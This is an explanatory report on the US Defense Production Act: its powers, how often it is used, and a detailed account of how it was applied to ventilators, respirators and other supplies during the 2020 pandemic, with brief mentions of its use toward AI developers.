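# The Defense Production Act in Crises and for Artificial Intelligence, 2020 to 2026

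## What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 US law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. It lets the federal government put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders, pay companies to expand production, and demand information from them. The Pentagon uses the act on nearly everything it buys. In the spring of 2020, however, when hospitals were short of ventilators and masks, federal officials used it late and unevenly. In 2023 the Biden administration used it to make developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems report to the government, before any AI disaster had occurred. These uses differ so much partly because the act contains quite different powers, which vary in who can use them, what the government must establish first, and how much choice a company has.

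### The 1950 law and what is left of it

The Korean War began in June 1950, and by September Congress had given President Truman broad control over the economy. *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), traces the law to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, much of whose authority had lapsed after World War II. The new act had seven titles, four of which let the president seize materials and property, fix wages and prices, force settlements in some labor disputes, and restrict consumer and real estate credit. Congress let all four lapse in 1953. *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025) dates the end of the wage, price and labor powers to April 30 and the end of the seizure and credit powers to June 30.

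The act no longer lets a president take over factories or cap prices, and it forbids wage and price controls unless Congress authorizes them by joint resolution. The House and Senate banking committees still oversee the act because in 1950 it was largely a law about the economy. Its remaining titles are Title I (priorities and allocations), Title III (expanding production) and Title VII (definitions, information and voluntary agreements). Most of their provisions are subject to a sunset date that Congress has moved more than fifty times and let pass in 2025.

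Nearly every power in these titles depends on the definition of "national defense", which Congress has repeatedly broadened. In 1950 it meant the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies concerned with defense. By 1992, according to Levin, the definition covered programs for military and energy production, military aid to foreign countries, stockpiling and space. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security and infrastructure aid to other countries in 2009.

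The 1994 change probably did the most to open the act to civilian crises. It takes its meaning from the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, which covers natural disasters as well as accidents and other human-caused events. "Critical infrastructure" is also a broad term, which the federal rule on health resources defines to include computer-based systems whose loss would badly damage the economy or public health. The government can use the act without finding that a war is under way or likely.

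### Ratings and allocation

Title I gives the president two powers. The priority power lets the president require companies to perform defense contracts before their other contracts, and to accept defense contracts if they can perform them. Employment contracts are exempt. The extent of the duty to accept contracts is open to dispute, and it became a practical question in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the act against the AI company Anthropic.

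The allocation power goes further, letting the government control who receives a scarce good, how much they get and on what conditions. The government can tell a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that have not arrived yet, to stop making one thing or divert materials to another, or to limit how much of a material it puts to a given use. Under the health rule, officials may use allocation only when ratings would fail to meet the need or would severely disrupt the normal economy, and they may not use it to ration goods at the retail level.

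The finding required for ratings is undemanding. *Executive Order 13603* (2012) delegates most of the president's powers under the act to departments. Under the order, the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security must determine in writing that a program is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". After that, individual orders supporting the program need no new finding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in its review *Defense Production Act* that there were 50 approved programs as of March 2025. They ranged from weapon systems to the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies.

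The conditions are stricter for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. A department must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet defense needs any other way without dislocating the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The president must personally approve the finding. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes this finding as a condition on all of Title I. Executive Order 13603 and the health rule require it only for control of the civilian market, and the large number of routine ratings is consistent with this narrower reading.

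A company that willfully refuses either kind of order commits a crime. Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, allows a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, and the government can also ask a court for an injunction. The maximum fine has been $10,000 since 1950. In November 2024 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates use of the act across the government, asked Congress to raise it to $100,000 because the current fine probably no longer deterred anyone. For a large manufacturer, the injunction and the threat to individual executives presumably matter more than the fine. A company that obeys is not liable for damages to customers whose orders it delays because of a rating, even if a court later holds the government's order invalid.

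### A rated order for infusion pumps

Suppose the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wants 2,000 infusion pumps for the Strategic National Stockpile, but the manufacturer has already promised its spring output to a hospital chain. This example is invented, but its steps follow the eCFR's *Health Resources Priorities and Allocations System (HRPAS)* (2024), the federal rule that covers drugs, medical devices and other health supplies.

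1. HHS writes the order. The stockpile is an approved program with the code M2, so the order carries the rating DO-M2. It also needs the signature of an authorized official, a statement that this is a rated order, and a delivery date, say June 3. "As soon as possible" does not count as a date.
2. The manufacturer replies in writing within 15 working days. In an emergency HHS can demand an answer much faster, in as little as six hours once a disaster has struck. The manufacturer may refuse if it does not supply infusion pumps, or if HHS will not meet its regular terms of sale and payment. It may not refuse because the hospital chain ordered first, and it may not charge HHS more than it charges other customers. If it cannot finish by June 3 at all, it has to turn down that date and offer the earliest one it can meet.
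3. The manufacturer passes the rating down. It orders motors, circuit boards and packaging under the same DO-M2 rating, and each supplier has to do the same with its own suppliers. A motor maker that has never sold anything to the government now has a legal duty to put these motors ahead of unrated work.
4. The manufacturer checks its schedule. If it can deliver to both customers on time, nothing changes for the hospital chain. If it cannot, the hospital chain waits, even when its pumps are already on the production line or ready to ship.
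5. If the manufacturer thinks the order causes it exceptional hardship, it can ask HHS for an exception and appeal a denial. It must normally keep complying in the meantime.

"DO" is the lower of two rating levels. A "DX" order takes precedence over DO and unrated orders, and a company has only 10 working days to answer it. If a DX order for July 15 arrives while the manufacturer is working on the stockpile's pumps, and the factory can meet both dates, the manufacturer keeps its schedule. If it can't, the stockpile has to wait along with the hospital chain. If two accepted DO orders conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first, regardless of which arrived first. Officials give DX ratings to few programs. At HHS, according to ASPR's *Title I*, the assistant secretary for preparedness and response can approve DO ratings, while the secretary decides on DX ratings.

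A rating changes which orders are filled first but does little to increase the number of pumps. HHS cannot use one to get more than it needs or to get delivery earlier than it needs. A manufacturer needs separate permission to use the rating to buy machinery for expanding its plant. In this example, the stockpile gains roughly what the hospital chain loses, at least until someone builds more capacity.

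Ratings also do not always pass down the supply chain as required. HHS and Defense Department officials told GAO that program offices and companies do not always understand how a rating applies to suppliers further down. An industry association reported cases where ratings never reached those suppliers, partly because vendors did not know they had to pass them on. FEMA officials said that agencies can generally track the ratings they place but cannot see whether a company moved other customers' orders to meet them.

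### Paying for capacity

Title III of the act is for building that capacity. The government can lend to a company or guarantee its loans, buy its output or commit to buying it later, subsidize domestic materials, and install equipment in privately owned plants. Companies in the United States and Canada are eligible, and a change in the law for fiscal year 2024 added companies in Australia and the United Kingdom.

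Before the government can use the act for purchases, subsidies or equipment, the president must sign a presidential determination that the item is essential to national defense, that US industry is unlikely to supply it in time without government action, and that the proposed support is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to fill the gap. The president cannot delegate this step. If actions under one determination would exceed $50 million in total, Congress must authorize them and the administration must wait 30 days after notifying the responsible committees.

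Defense Department officials told GAO that getting the required determination takes 6 to 12 months. The president can waive the requirements during a declared national emergency, or on finding that a shortage would severely impair national defense. GAO counted four broad waivers between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. Congress must also appropriate money for Title III, and the fund that pays for it may carry over no more than $750 million in uncommitted money from one year to the next.

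Participation in Title III is voluntary, and a company can turn down an offer without penalty. Companies that accept are bound by a contract. The Defense Department checks their progress every quarter and, where practical, requires them to contribute their own funds. Companies supplied about 28 percent of the $4 billion spent on the department's Title III projects from 2018 to 2024.

### Information and cooperation between competitors

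Much of Title VII is administrative, including the definitions and the sunset date. It also provides for a reserve of business executives who could enter government in an emergency, though no agency set one up between 2018 and 2024. The title also gives the government power to review foreign takeovers of US companies, and officials run those reviews as a separate system.

Section 705, in the same title, lets the president use regulations, subpoenas or other means to obtain whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the act. The Commerce Department uses this power for industrial base surveys, which are mandatory questionnaires about a sector's production and weak points. Before sending a survey, officials must define its scope and purpose and make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data, but they do not have to find that a shortage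 or emergency exists.

Refusing to answer carries the same maximum penalty as refusal under Title I, a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, according to the statute's text on govinfo. The statute also bars the government from publishing companies' answers if it deems them confidential or the company requests confidentiality, unless the president determines that withholding them would harm national defense. Commerce completed or began 17 of these assessments between 2018 and 2024, on subjects such as microelectronics and vaccine ingredients. Each generally takes one to two years.

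The other working power in Title VII is the voluntary agreement, which lets competitors coordinate under government sponsorship. It gives them a special legal defense against the antitrust suits that such coordination could ordinarily bring. The president or a delegated official must first determine that a condition exists that may directly threaten national defense or preparedness for it. Companies can decline to join. The Transportation Department has maintained two such agreements with shipping companies since the 1980s and 1990s, to secure cargo ships and tankers in a war.

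### Powers the departments already hold

The statute gives nearly all of this authority to the president, who delegates it because one person could not approve millions of orders. The law firm Covington (2026) describes Executive Order 13603, which President Obama signed in March 2012 to replace a 1994 Clinton order, as the government's operating manual for the act. The order divides the Title I powers by type of good: Agriculture has food, Energy has energy, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil transportation, Defense has water, and Commerce has everything else. Although Defense is by far the heaviest user of the act, it rates its weapons contracts under authority that Commerce has delegated to it.

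Because of this standing delegation, departments already hold some authority when a crisis arrives. For example, the health secretary has in principle been able since 2012 to put ratings on medical orders for approved programs without any new step by the president. The secretary therefore already had much of the Title I authority over medical resources that President Trump delegated for COVID-19 on March 18, 2020. Only the president can approve control of the civilian market or make the Title III determinations for purchases and subsidies. The 2012 order had delegated those determinations to agency heads, but Congress later amended the act to prevent this.

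Presidents keep changing how these powers are delegated. The White House order *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (March 13, 2026) gave the energy secretary the same authority as the commerce secretary over a set of Title I powers for domestic energy supplies. It also clarified that, under President Trump's 2025 declaration of an energy emergency, agency heads who already hold a delegated power can use it without first sending the president a recommendation. A second order with the same title, dated September 8, 2026, added the interior secretary. Interior and Energy can now each use the Title I energy powers independently, and most disputes between them go to a White House energy council.

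### What "invoking" the act can mean

News reports use the word "invoke" for at least four different things, and a company may have no new duty after some of them.

- A president or secretary makes a finding, a formal statement that the legal conditions for some power hold. In Executive Order 14387, for instance, the White House recorded that elemental phosphorus and glyphosate herbicides met the scarcity test for control of the civilian market. A finding makes a power available, and by itself obliges no producer to ship anything.
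- The president delegates a power to a department, as in March 2020. Officials gain authority, or get it confirmed, and may or may not go on to use it.
- An agency places a rated order with a named company, or issues an allocation order. Only here does a particular company have to do something it could otherwise decline. After the hurricanes of 2017, FEMA issued 515 rated orders and contracts between August 25 and November 30, for purposes such as housing construction and restoring electrical systems.
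- An agency signs a funded contract under Title III, and a willing company receives money to produce more.

A single document can take several of these steps at once. President Trump's minerals order of March 2025 both invoked Title III powers and delegated them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration's Invocation of the Defense Production Act for Mineral Production* (2025). The steps can also be months apart. In December 2023 President Biden issued a determination, with a waiver, that let HHS use Title III for essential medicines, but HHS did not make its first two awards, worth $26 million together, until August and September 2024.

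### How much the government uses it

GAO asked seven departments how they had used the act from fiscal years 2018 through 2024. They reported over 2.5 million priority ratings and 222 Title III investments worth about $3.2 billion.

| Department | Priority ratings | Title III investments | Value of investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | about 2.1 million | 208 | about $2.9 billion |
| Energy | 412,204 | 12 | $250 million |
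| Homeland Security | 1,536 | 0 | – |
| Health and Human Services | 82 | 2 | $26 million |
| Commerce | 13 | 0 | – |

Agriculture and Transportation reported no ratings at all.

The Defense Department accounts for 84 percent of the ratings, but its figure is a rough estimate. Because the department rates all its procurement contracts, officials counted the main contracts they had awarded each year. For most of those suppliers, the rating is a standard clause in a deal they wanted anyway, and some welcome it because it helps them get parts sooner. Two million ratings are therefore poor evidence that the government often compels unwilling companies.

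The Energy Department's large number of ratings is also military. All but four came from the agency that looks after nuclear weapons, for what *Defense Production Act* (Russell, 2025), GAO's testimony to Congress, calls nuclear missile programs. Without those and the Defense Department's ratings, about 1,600 remain over seven years, fewer than one in a thousand of all ratings.

The Defense Department made Title III investments well outside weapons. Its largest category, about $938 million, was the response to COVID-19. Roughly $730 million of that supported companies that the pandemic had put in financial difficulty, and about $208 million went to health resources. The departments made one Title III loan in the period, $410 million in 2023 to a maker of vaccines and medicines. Levin found no sign that anyone used Title III between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s.

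The record shows little use of allocation. GAO counts one order, in April 2020, for scarce medical supplies. FEMA officials told GAO that it was the first for finished products. Earlier orders had dealt with raw materials. Neenan and Nicastro wrote in 2023 that no president had used allocation since the end of the Cold War, but their source was a government report covering 2017.

The government used ratings for civilian purposes before the pandemic. In 2001 it used Title I to give priority to natural gas purchases for California utilities facing blackouts, and the Senate banking committee held a hearing on this that February. Later examples include hurricane protection in Louisiana in 2013 and disaster relief in Puerto Rico in 2017. These uses were small and occasional, and most of the experience with them was outside the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS placed only 82 ratings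 in seven years, including those for the pandemic.

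## Ventilators in 2020

When COVID-19 arrived, the job of buying ventilators fell to HHS, a department that had hardly used the act. A ventilator moves air into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe well enough on their own. US health facilities had about 160,000 of them when the outbreak began, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *COVID-19* (2020), a briefing for members of Congress. The federal government had far fewer in reserve. By April 12 officials had sent out or were sending 10,888 and had 6,924 left, which implies they started with roughly 18,000. A FEMA official later told GAO that there had been concern about running out.

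### From the first emergency to the first contract

It took 68 days to get from the first federal emergency declaration to the first rated contracts for ventilators.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since previous step | Days since January 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Public health emergency | – | 0 |
| March 13 | National emergency | 42 | 42 |
| March 18 | Executive Order 13909 | 5 | 47 |
| March 27 | Memorandum on General Motors | 9 | 56 |
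| April 2 | Memorandum on six ventilator makers | 6 | 62 |
| April 8 | HHS announces its first rated ventilator contracts | 6 | 68 |

The health secretary made the January declaration under public health law. It gave HHS more flexibility with money, staff and reporting rules but had no effect under the Defense Production Act. On March 13 the president declared an emergency under the National Emergencies Act and the Stafford Act. The first lets a president use emergency powers in other statutes if he cites them. The Stafford Act declaration covered the whole country, so governors did not have to request one for each state. HHS needed none of these declarations to place a rated order because the Defense Production Act already covered emergency preparedness.

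President Trump first invoked the act on March 18, in *Executive Order 13909* (2020). He found that ventilators and protective equipment met the act's scarcity test for controlling the civilian market, and he delegated the Title I powers over health resources to the health secretary. The finding probably added more than the delegation, which mostly confirmed powers the secretary already held. HHS could now decide which hospitals or states got ventilators first.

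But the order named no company and set no quantity, price or delivery date. It made powers available but did not require anyone to produce anything. A week later, the Congressional Research Service (2020) observed that the administration had not yet publicly directed the private sector to do anything under the order.

On March 27, the president's *Memorandum on an Order Under the Defense Production Act of 1950* (White House, 2020) directed the health secretary to use any authority in the act to require General Motors (GM) to "accept, perform, and prioritize" ventilator contracts. It let the secretary decide how many ventilators to require. The order was addressed to the secretary rather than to GM, which had no contract to accept until HHS produced one 12 days later.

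In the second White House memorandum of that title (2020), dated April 2, the president told HHS to "facilitate the supply of materials" to six ventilator manufacturers: General Electric (GE), Hill-Rom, Medtronic, ResMed, Philips and Vyaire. The memorandum did not order these companies to make ventilators, and any compulsion would have fallen on the firms that sold them parts. In the White House's *Statement on Signing a Memorandum on an Order* (2020), he thanked the manufacturers for already raising production and said that the order would remove obstacles in their supply chains.

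A manufacturer with a rated order could already pass the rating down to its suppliers to get parts, but on April 2 HHS had not yet announced a rated order for ventilators. In practice, HHS could help the six companies get parts by buying ventilators from them under rated contracts. It announced a rated contract with Philips on April 8 and with the other five on April 13. FEMA officials told GAO that ventilator requests did not go through the interagency review used for other requests because the president's memoranda had approved them directly.

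### General Motors and Ventec

GM had no ventilator of its own, but its partner, Ventec Life Systems, a small manufacturer in Washington state, had a design that regulators had cleared in 2017. According to the companies' account in MCADCafe's *First General Motors-Ventec Critical Care V+Pro Ventilators Ready for Delivery*, their executives first spoke on March 17, the day before Executive Order 13909. A GM team flew to Seattle on March 19. The next day GM brought in its suppliers, and within 72 hours they had a plan for sourcing every part. Crews began preparing a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, on March 25.

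Meanwhile, President Trump was arguing against compelling companies. Gittleson (2020), in *Defense Production Act could help amid coronavirus, even as President Trump resists*, reported that he said on March 22 that he disliked the idea of "nationalizing our business" and cited Venezuela as a warning. On March 24, he said that the threat of the act gave him leverage over companies, that they were doing as he asked, and that he did not have to use it.

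Three days later, Trump used the Act against General Motors, which was already preparing to produce ventilators. In a White House statement (2020) on the GM memorandum, he called the negotiations productive but too slow for the emergency, and said that "GM was wasting time." He had also attacked GM over its price and production estimates, according to Autoblog (2020), which called the exchange a "bizarre back-and-forth drama" and noted that he later praised the company. By mid-April, his trade adviser, Peter Navarro, was praising GM's speed in a statement included in the company's own announcement.

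General Motors' *Ventec Life Systems and GM Partner to Mass Produce Critical Care Ventilators* (2020), released on the day of the memorandum, said that the two companies could ship the first machines in April and increase production to more than 10,000 a month. They had plans to source over 700 parts, enough for as many as 200,000 ventilators, and GM said it would work at cost. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Orders GM to Make Ventilators Under Defense Production Law* (2020) reported that GM was within weeks of starting production when the order came. Michigan Public (2020) reported that GM had also indicated it would mass-produce ventilators with or without a mandate.

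The memorandum therefore did not cause GM to start making ventilators. The company still lacked a firm order, and the announcement made its April shipments and production rate depend on "the needs of the federal government". An ordinary purchase contract could have provided that order. The memorandum may have shortened the negotiations, but they were already under way, so it is hard to know by how much.

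It is also unclear whether HHS could have forced GM to make ventilators if the company had refused. Under the health rule, a company may reject a rated order for something it does not supply, and GM had never sold a ventilator. Nobody had to resolve the question because GM wanted the work.

Under the contract HHS announced on April 8, GM would supply 30,000 ventilators for $489.4 million, with 6,132 due by June 1 and the rest by the end of August. GAO lists the award as $476.1 million, dated May 4, but warns that it could not verify all of its dates. At the announced price, each machine cost about $16,300, slightly less than the $16,800 that a distributor had charged the Department of Veterans Affairs a year earlier, according to Today's Medical Developments' *GM wins $489 million ventilator contract*.

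GM began mass production in mid-April, about four weeks after the first call with Ventec. According to MotorwayAmerica's *First GM-Ventec critical care ventilators ready for delivery* (2020), GM planned to ship just over 600 ventilators that month and almost half the order by the end of June. General Motors (2020) announced that the 30,000th ventilator reached HHS on August 31, which met the final deadline.

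### What HHS ordered and what arrived

In April HHS signed ten contracts, worth about $2.9 billion, for 187,431 ventilators. RT Magazine, a trade publication for respiratory therapists, described all ten as rated, but HHS's announcement of April 13, reprinted as AllOnGeorgia's *HHS Announces New Ventilator Contracts, Orders Now Totaling Over 130,000 Ventilators*, distinguishes the Hamilton and Zoll contracts from the rated ones. GAO later counted nine rated contracts for 180,906 ventilators, worth $2.34 billion. Its list includes Zoll's contract and a July order from another company, but not Hamilton's contract.

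The outcomes of five of the largest contracts varied a great deal:

| Supplier | Ordered | Approximate price each | Last delivery due | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE with Ford | 50,000 | $6,700 | July 13 | 50,000 by early September |
| GM with Ventec | 30,000 | $16,300 | August 31 | 30,000 by August 31 |
| Philips | 43,000 | $15,000 | December | 12,300, remainder cancelled |
| Vyaire | 22,000 | $18,500 | June 29 | at most 4,000, remainder cancelled |
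| Hamilton (unrated) | 14,115 or 25,574 | $39,100 or $21,600 | July 3 | at most 4,518, remainder cancelled |

The machines differ, so their prices are not directly comparable. Ford built a simple model that runs on air pressure without electricity. Medical Xpress' *GM, Ford finish making 80,000 ventilators* (2020) confirms that both carmakers filled their orders, although Ford seems to have finished several weeks after its deadline. The two figures for Hamilton come from HHS in April and from Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Prematurely Cancels Ventilator Contracts with Three Makers* (2020). The larger figure is probably right for the final contract, because MedTech Dive quotes an HHS estimate that ending the Hamilton and Vyaire deals removed more than 38,000 machines, and the total is that high only with the larger figure.

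Vyaire's contract suggests that a priority rating does not guarantee on-time delivery. The company was supposed to deliver 9,100 ventilators by June 1 and all 22,000 by June 29, but HHS ended the contract two months later with total deliveries to be no more than 4,000. HHS said it canceled because it no longer needed the machines. Falling demand explains why the government stopped buying, but not why so few ventilators had arrived, unless HHS had already relaxed the schedule.

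The best-known figure for these orders doesn't account for the cancellations. HHS and FEMA officials told GAO that nearly all of the roughly 181,000 ventilators on rated contracts had arrived by September 2020. That cannot be literally true, because HHS cancelled 30,700 machines from Philips and about 18,000 from Vyaire, or 27 percent of the original total. Elsewhere in the same audit, an HHS official says only that "the majority" had arrived. "Nearly all" would make sense if the officials were counting against the reduced orders, about 132,000 machines. That is at least compatible with the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration cancels ventilator orders, saying stockpile is full* (2020), which reported nearly 120,000 ventilators available in the stockpile at the start of September.

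Very few of them were there for the spring peak. The first national wave of COVID-19 hospitalizations crested around the middle of April, just as GM was starting its line. HHS never gave GAO detailed delivery records, so its schedule has to stand in for a monthly count:

- **April:** GM planned just over 600 machines and Ford 1,500.
- **May:** the contracts in place on April 13 were to supply 6,190 machines by May 8. With Ford's contract added, the total was to pass 41,000 by the end of the month.
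- **June to August:** cumulative deliveries were to pass 156,000 by the end of August, according to a later report in RT Magazine.
- **September to December:** the remaining machines would bring the total to 187,431.

Vyaire and Hamilton fell far short of their promised deliveries. Even if every company had delivered on schedule, less than a quarter of the ventilators would have arrived by the end of May. The administration had set a goal of 100,000 machines in 100 days, and Rivers (2020) reported that Health Secretary Alex Azar said the contracts would exceed it. That goal was reasonable for a second wave, but the new machines could do little for New York in April. Hospitals there depended on the machines they already had, on improvised substitutes, and on 4,400 ventilators from the federal reserve.

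### What the government paid Philips

The Philips contract drew the most serious accusation of overpayment. Democratic staff of a House subcommittee made the accusation in July 2020 in the House Oversight Committee's *The Trump Administration's Failures in Contract Management and Inept Negotiation* (2020), using emails and contracts that Philips had provided.

In 2014, HHS hired Philips to develop a ventilator for the stockpile, with an option to buy 10,000 at $3,280 each. All 10,000 were originally due by June 2019, but development ran late. HHS granted one extension under President Obama and three more under President Trump, and it did not exercise the option until September 2019. The first 2,500 ventilators were then due in June 2020.

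On January 21, 2020, the day of the first confirmed US case, Philips emailed HHS and offered to speed up shipments. HHS did not take up the offer until March 4. Philips then proposed a change to the contract that it said would help, and HHS agreed the next day. HHS waited until March 10 to ask how much time the change would save, and Philips replied that it could not commit to any. HHS signed anyway on March 11. The amendment removed the interim deadlines, so Philips owed nothing until September 2022.

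The White House, with Navarro as chief negotiator, meanwhile arranged a separate purchase from Philips. On March 24, the same day the president described the act as leverage, the company offered 43,000 of its EV300 ventilators at $15,000 each. Two days later it had a letter contract for the $646.7 million it had proposed, including accessories. The subcommittee's staff found no sign that anyone had tried to negotiate a lower price. They also found that Navarro had promised to pay half in advance, but HHS contracting staff cut the advance to 10 percent.

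The staff concluded that the EV300 and the $3,280 stockpile model were functionally identical and that the government had wasted up to $504 million. That figure is the price difference multiplied by 43,000, and it assumes that Philips could and would have made that many machines in an emergency at a price it had agreed in 2014 for 10,000. Philips said that it had made the stockpile version only in small batches and could expand production of other models faster, though the staff pointed out that the EV300 was only just coming onto the market. A later letter from the House Oversight Committee (2020) records that Philips did not recognize the report's conclusions, and another (2020) records that a White House spokesman called the report misleading.

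The prices other customers paid for the same EV300 are a better comparison. Philips took orders for 5,339 from 92 other US buyers between December 2019 and May 2020, and none paid more than HHS. One buyer in Missouri paid $9,327 for a single machine, and one in Florida paid $10,400 each for 155. At the Florida price, the government's 43,000 would have cost about $198 million less. The price difference also raises a question about the rating, since companies may not charge extra on rated orders. Philips described its product for HHS as a bundled configuration, which may account for some of the difference, but the contract listed $1.7 million of circuits and filters separately.

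The actual loss was smaller than any of these totals because HHS cancelled most of the order. Philips (2020) announced on August 31 that it would stop at 12,300 machines. The extra cost of those machines was about $144 million compared with the 2014 price, or $57 million compared with the Florida price, before any costs of ending the contract. In July, HHS's inspector general had announced an audit of the five largest ventilator contracts, according to ProPublica's *The Trump Administration Is Backing Out of a $647 Million Ventilator Deal*.

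### Whether earlier use would have mattered

Many governors and members of Congress thought in March that the president was acting too slowly. Gittleson reported that sixteen state attorneys general had asked the president to use the act fully, while states competed with each other for equipment. Supply chain specialists were more divided. Nick Vyas of the University of Southern California was sure the act would help. Kaitlin Wowak, who teaches at a business school, doubted that using it in late March would have an immediate effect, because factories take time to convert. She thought a faster response could have avoided some of the delay.

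GM's own pace makes a rough test possible. It needed about 29 days to get from the first call with Ventec to mass production, and its contract allowed another 47 days to reach 6,132 machines. The same schedule with different starting dates gives quite different results:

- Had GM started on March 13, with the national emergency, it would have gained four days.
- Had the president signed the GM memorandum on March 18 instead of March 27, the gain would have been nine days at most. It was probably less, since GM did not have its parts plan until about March 23. A few hundred more machines might have reached hospitals by the peak.
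- Had GM started on January 31, mass production would have begun around February 29, and the 6,132 machines would have been ready by about April 16.

The last of these would have nearly doubled what remained in the federal reserve at the peak. The argument for earlier action is therefore about late January and February. The nine days between the two March documents got most of the attention at the time but mattered much less.

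Starting in February would have been harder in one respect, because car plants were still busy and GM would have had to give up other production for a disease with few confirmed US cases. GAO notes that the carmakers had excess capacity when they took on this work, and GM had to call workers back to Kokomo. Fewer companies would have volunteered in February, so the government would have needed to make a large purchase commitment or compel a company to make ventilators. The act could therefore have made a difference in February that it did not make in March.

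Philips is a second test because it already had a cleared design and a federal contract when it wrote to HHS in January. The subcommittee's staff argued that if HHS had held the company to its earlier deadlines, all 10,000 stockpile ventilators would have been ready before the pandemic. That claim seems too strong because regulators did not clear the design until July 2019, and enforcing a deadline would not by itself have finished the development work. But if HHS had exercised its option as soon as the design was cleared, the first 2,500 ventilators would have been due in mid-April 2020. A prompt reply in January might also have sped up some of those deliveries, although Philips would not promise any acceleration in March and had delivered only 200 ventilators by the end of June.

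There is less evidence on parts. The president's April 2 memorandum implies that the established makers were having trouble getting components, and early ratings would have moved them up their suppliers' queues. But GM found sources for all its parts in three days without a rating. Ratings would also have done little to stop states from outbidding each other. A rated federal order takes priority over a state's order but doesn't cancel it, and a FEMA official told GAO that the White House task force considered states' own purchases from a manufacturer before approving use of the act. To end the bidding, the government would have had to buy for everyone or allocate the supply.

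The worst forecasts of demand, however, did not come true. HHS said in April that ventilators from the stockpile had helped keep hospitals in states such as New York from running out. Washington state was returning more than 400 ventilators to the federal reserve while New York City was critically short, according to headlines collected in Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS contracts Philips to make 43,000 ventilators for $646M*. By April 19 the president was calling the country "the king of ventilators". Democrats later took the September cancellations as proof that he had bought far too many. One interpretation is that voluntary conversion was enough, and that more compulsion would have added paperwork and surplus machines. Steve Ganyard, a former State Department official, had told Gittleson in March that the best thing the government could do was to "just write a check".

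The surplus is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody in February or March could count on it. Officials had to plan for a disease that might overwhelm every large city at once, and having too many ventilators would have done much less harm than having too few. HHS was also responsible for the supply, and its statement about New York leaves out how hospitals coped. In March the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on using anesthesia machines and sleep apnea devices in place of ventilators. A hospital can use these devices to avoid running out and still give some patients worse care. Several thousand extra ventilators in early April would probably have helped New York and New Jersey, but how many lives they would have saved is unknown.

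Better distribution might have helped as much as earlier production. By mid-April, the administration had learned that up to 60,000 ventilators around the country were unused, according to a press digest in KFF Health News, *Federal Ventilator Program Would Allow Hospitals To Send Unused Machines*. No factory could have added nearly that many by then. The Commerce Department's usual surveys under the act would have been much too slow to find them. Executive Order 13909 had given HHS the power to control where ventilators went, but HHS asked hospitals to lend them instead. In the first week, 20 health systems offered just over 4,000.

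## Masks, tests, meat plants and vaccines in 2020 and 2021

Ventilators accounted for about 60 percent of the money in GAO's first count of pandemic awards. Hospitals were also short of masks, gloves and test swabs, and federal officials used a different mix of powers for almost all of these goods. Respirator makers got rated orders and money for their factories. Federal support for swabs began with a factory subsidy and no rated order, and meatpackers got an executive order that imposed no requirements on plants. Cecire judged in *COVID-19 and Domestic PPE Production and Distribution* that officials were applying the act selectively and unevenly.

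| Good | First step under the act | Main power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarded supplies | March 23, 2020 | Ban on hoarding | First seizure within a week, in small quantities |
| N95 respirators | Late March or early April 2020 | Ratings, export control, Title III | Short until at least November 2020, enough US capacity by May 2021 |
| Medical gloves | April 10, 2020 | Export control | Nitrile gloves still almost all imported in 2021 |
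| Test swabs | April 19, 2020 | Title III | Funds to double one maker's output |
| Meat and poultry | April 28, 2020 | Finding and delegation | Letters to plants and governors, no ratings |
| Vaccine syringes | May 2020 | Ratings | Three rated contracts that month |
| Vaccines and treatments | July to September 2020 | Ratings | Steadier supplies for vaccine makers, at some cost to other medicines |

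### Respirators and the dispute with 3M

An N95 respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters out at least 95 percent of fine airborne particles. US factories produced about 46 million in March 2020, and 3M made most of them. Before the pandemic, the main buyers were industries such as construction and mining.

On April 2, President Trump ordered the homeland security secretary to use any authority in the act to acquire N95s from 3M (White House, *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding 3M Company*). FEMA's administrator was to decide how many. That night Trump tweeted, "We hit 3M hard today" (Brennan 2020, *3M questions Trump order to halt respirator exports*).

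3M was willing to put FEMA first but objected to a separate request that it stop sending US-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. 3M (2020) replied the next day that health workers there depended on its respirators. It also warned that other countries would probably retaliate with export bans, which would leave the United States with fewer respirators than before.

The April 2 memorandum did not address exports. IndustryWeek's *3M Resists White House Request to Stop Mask Exports* noted that the president had not explicitly ordered 3M to stop exporting masks, but an Associated Press story carried by the Georgina Post, a Canadian local news site, reported that he had used the act to do so. A second memorandum on April 3 imposed the formal export control, which FEMA carried out with an allocation order on April 10. FEMA's *Applying the Defense Production Act* (2020) describes how customs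 officers held outgoing shipments of respirators, surgical masks and surgical gloves while FEMA decided whether to return them to the US market, buy them or let them leave. FEMA said it was targeting brokers, distributors and other intermediaries.

By then 3M and the administration had settled. 3M (2020) announced on April 6 that it would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mostly from its factory in China, and keep exporting to Canada and Latin America. The administration promised to work on the export and regulatory restrictions that stood in the way. President Trump said that "the 3M saga ends very happily," according to Caixin Global's *Amid Medical Supply Spat With Canada, US Gives 3M Green Light* (2020).

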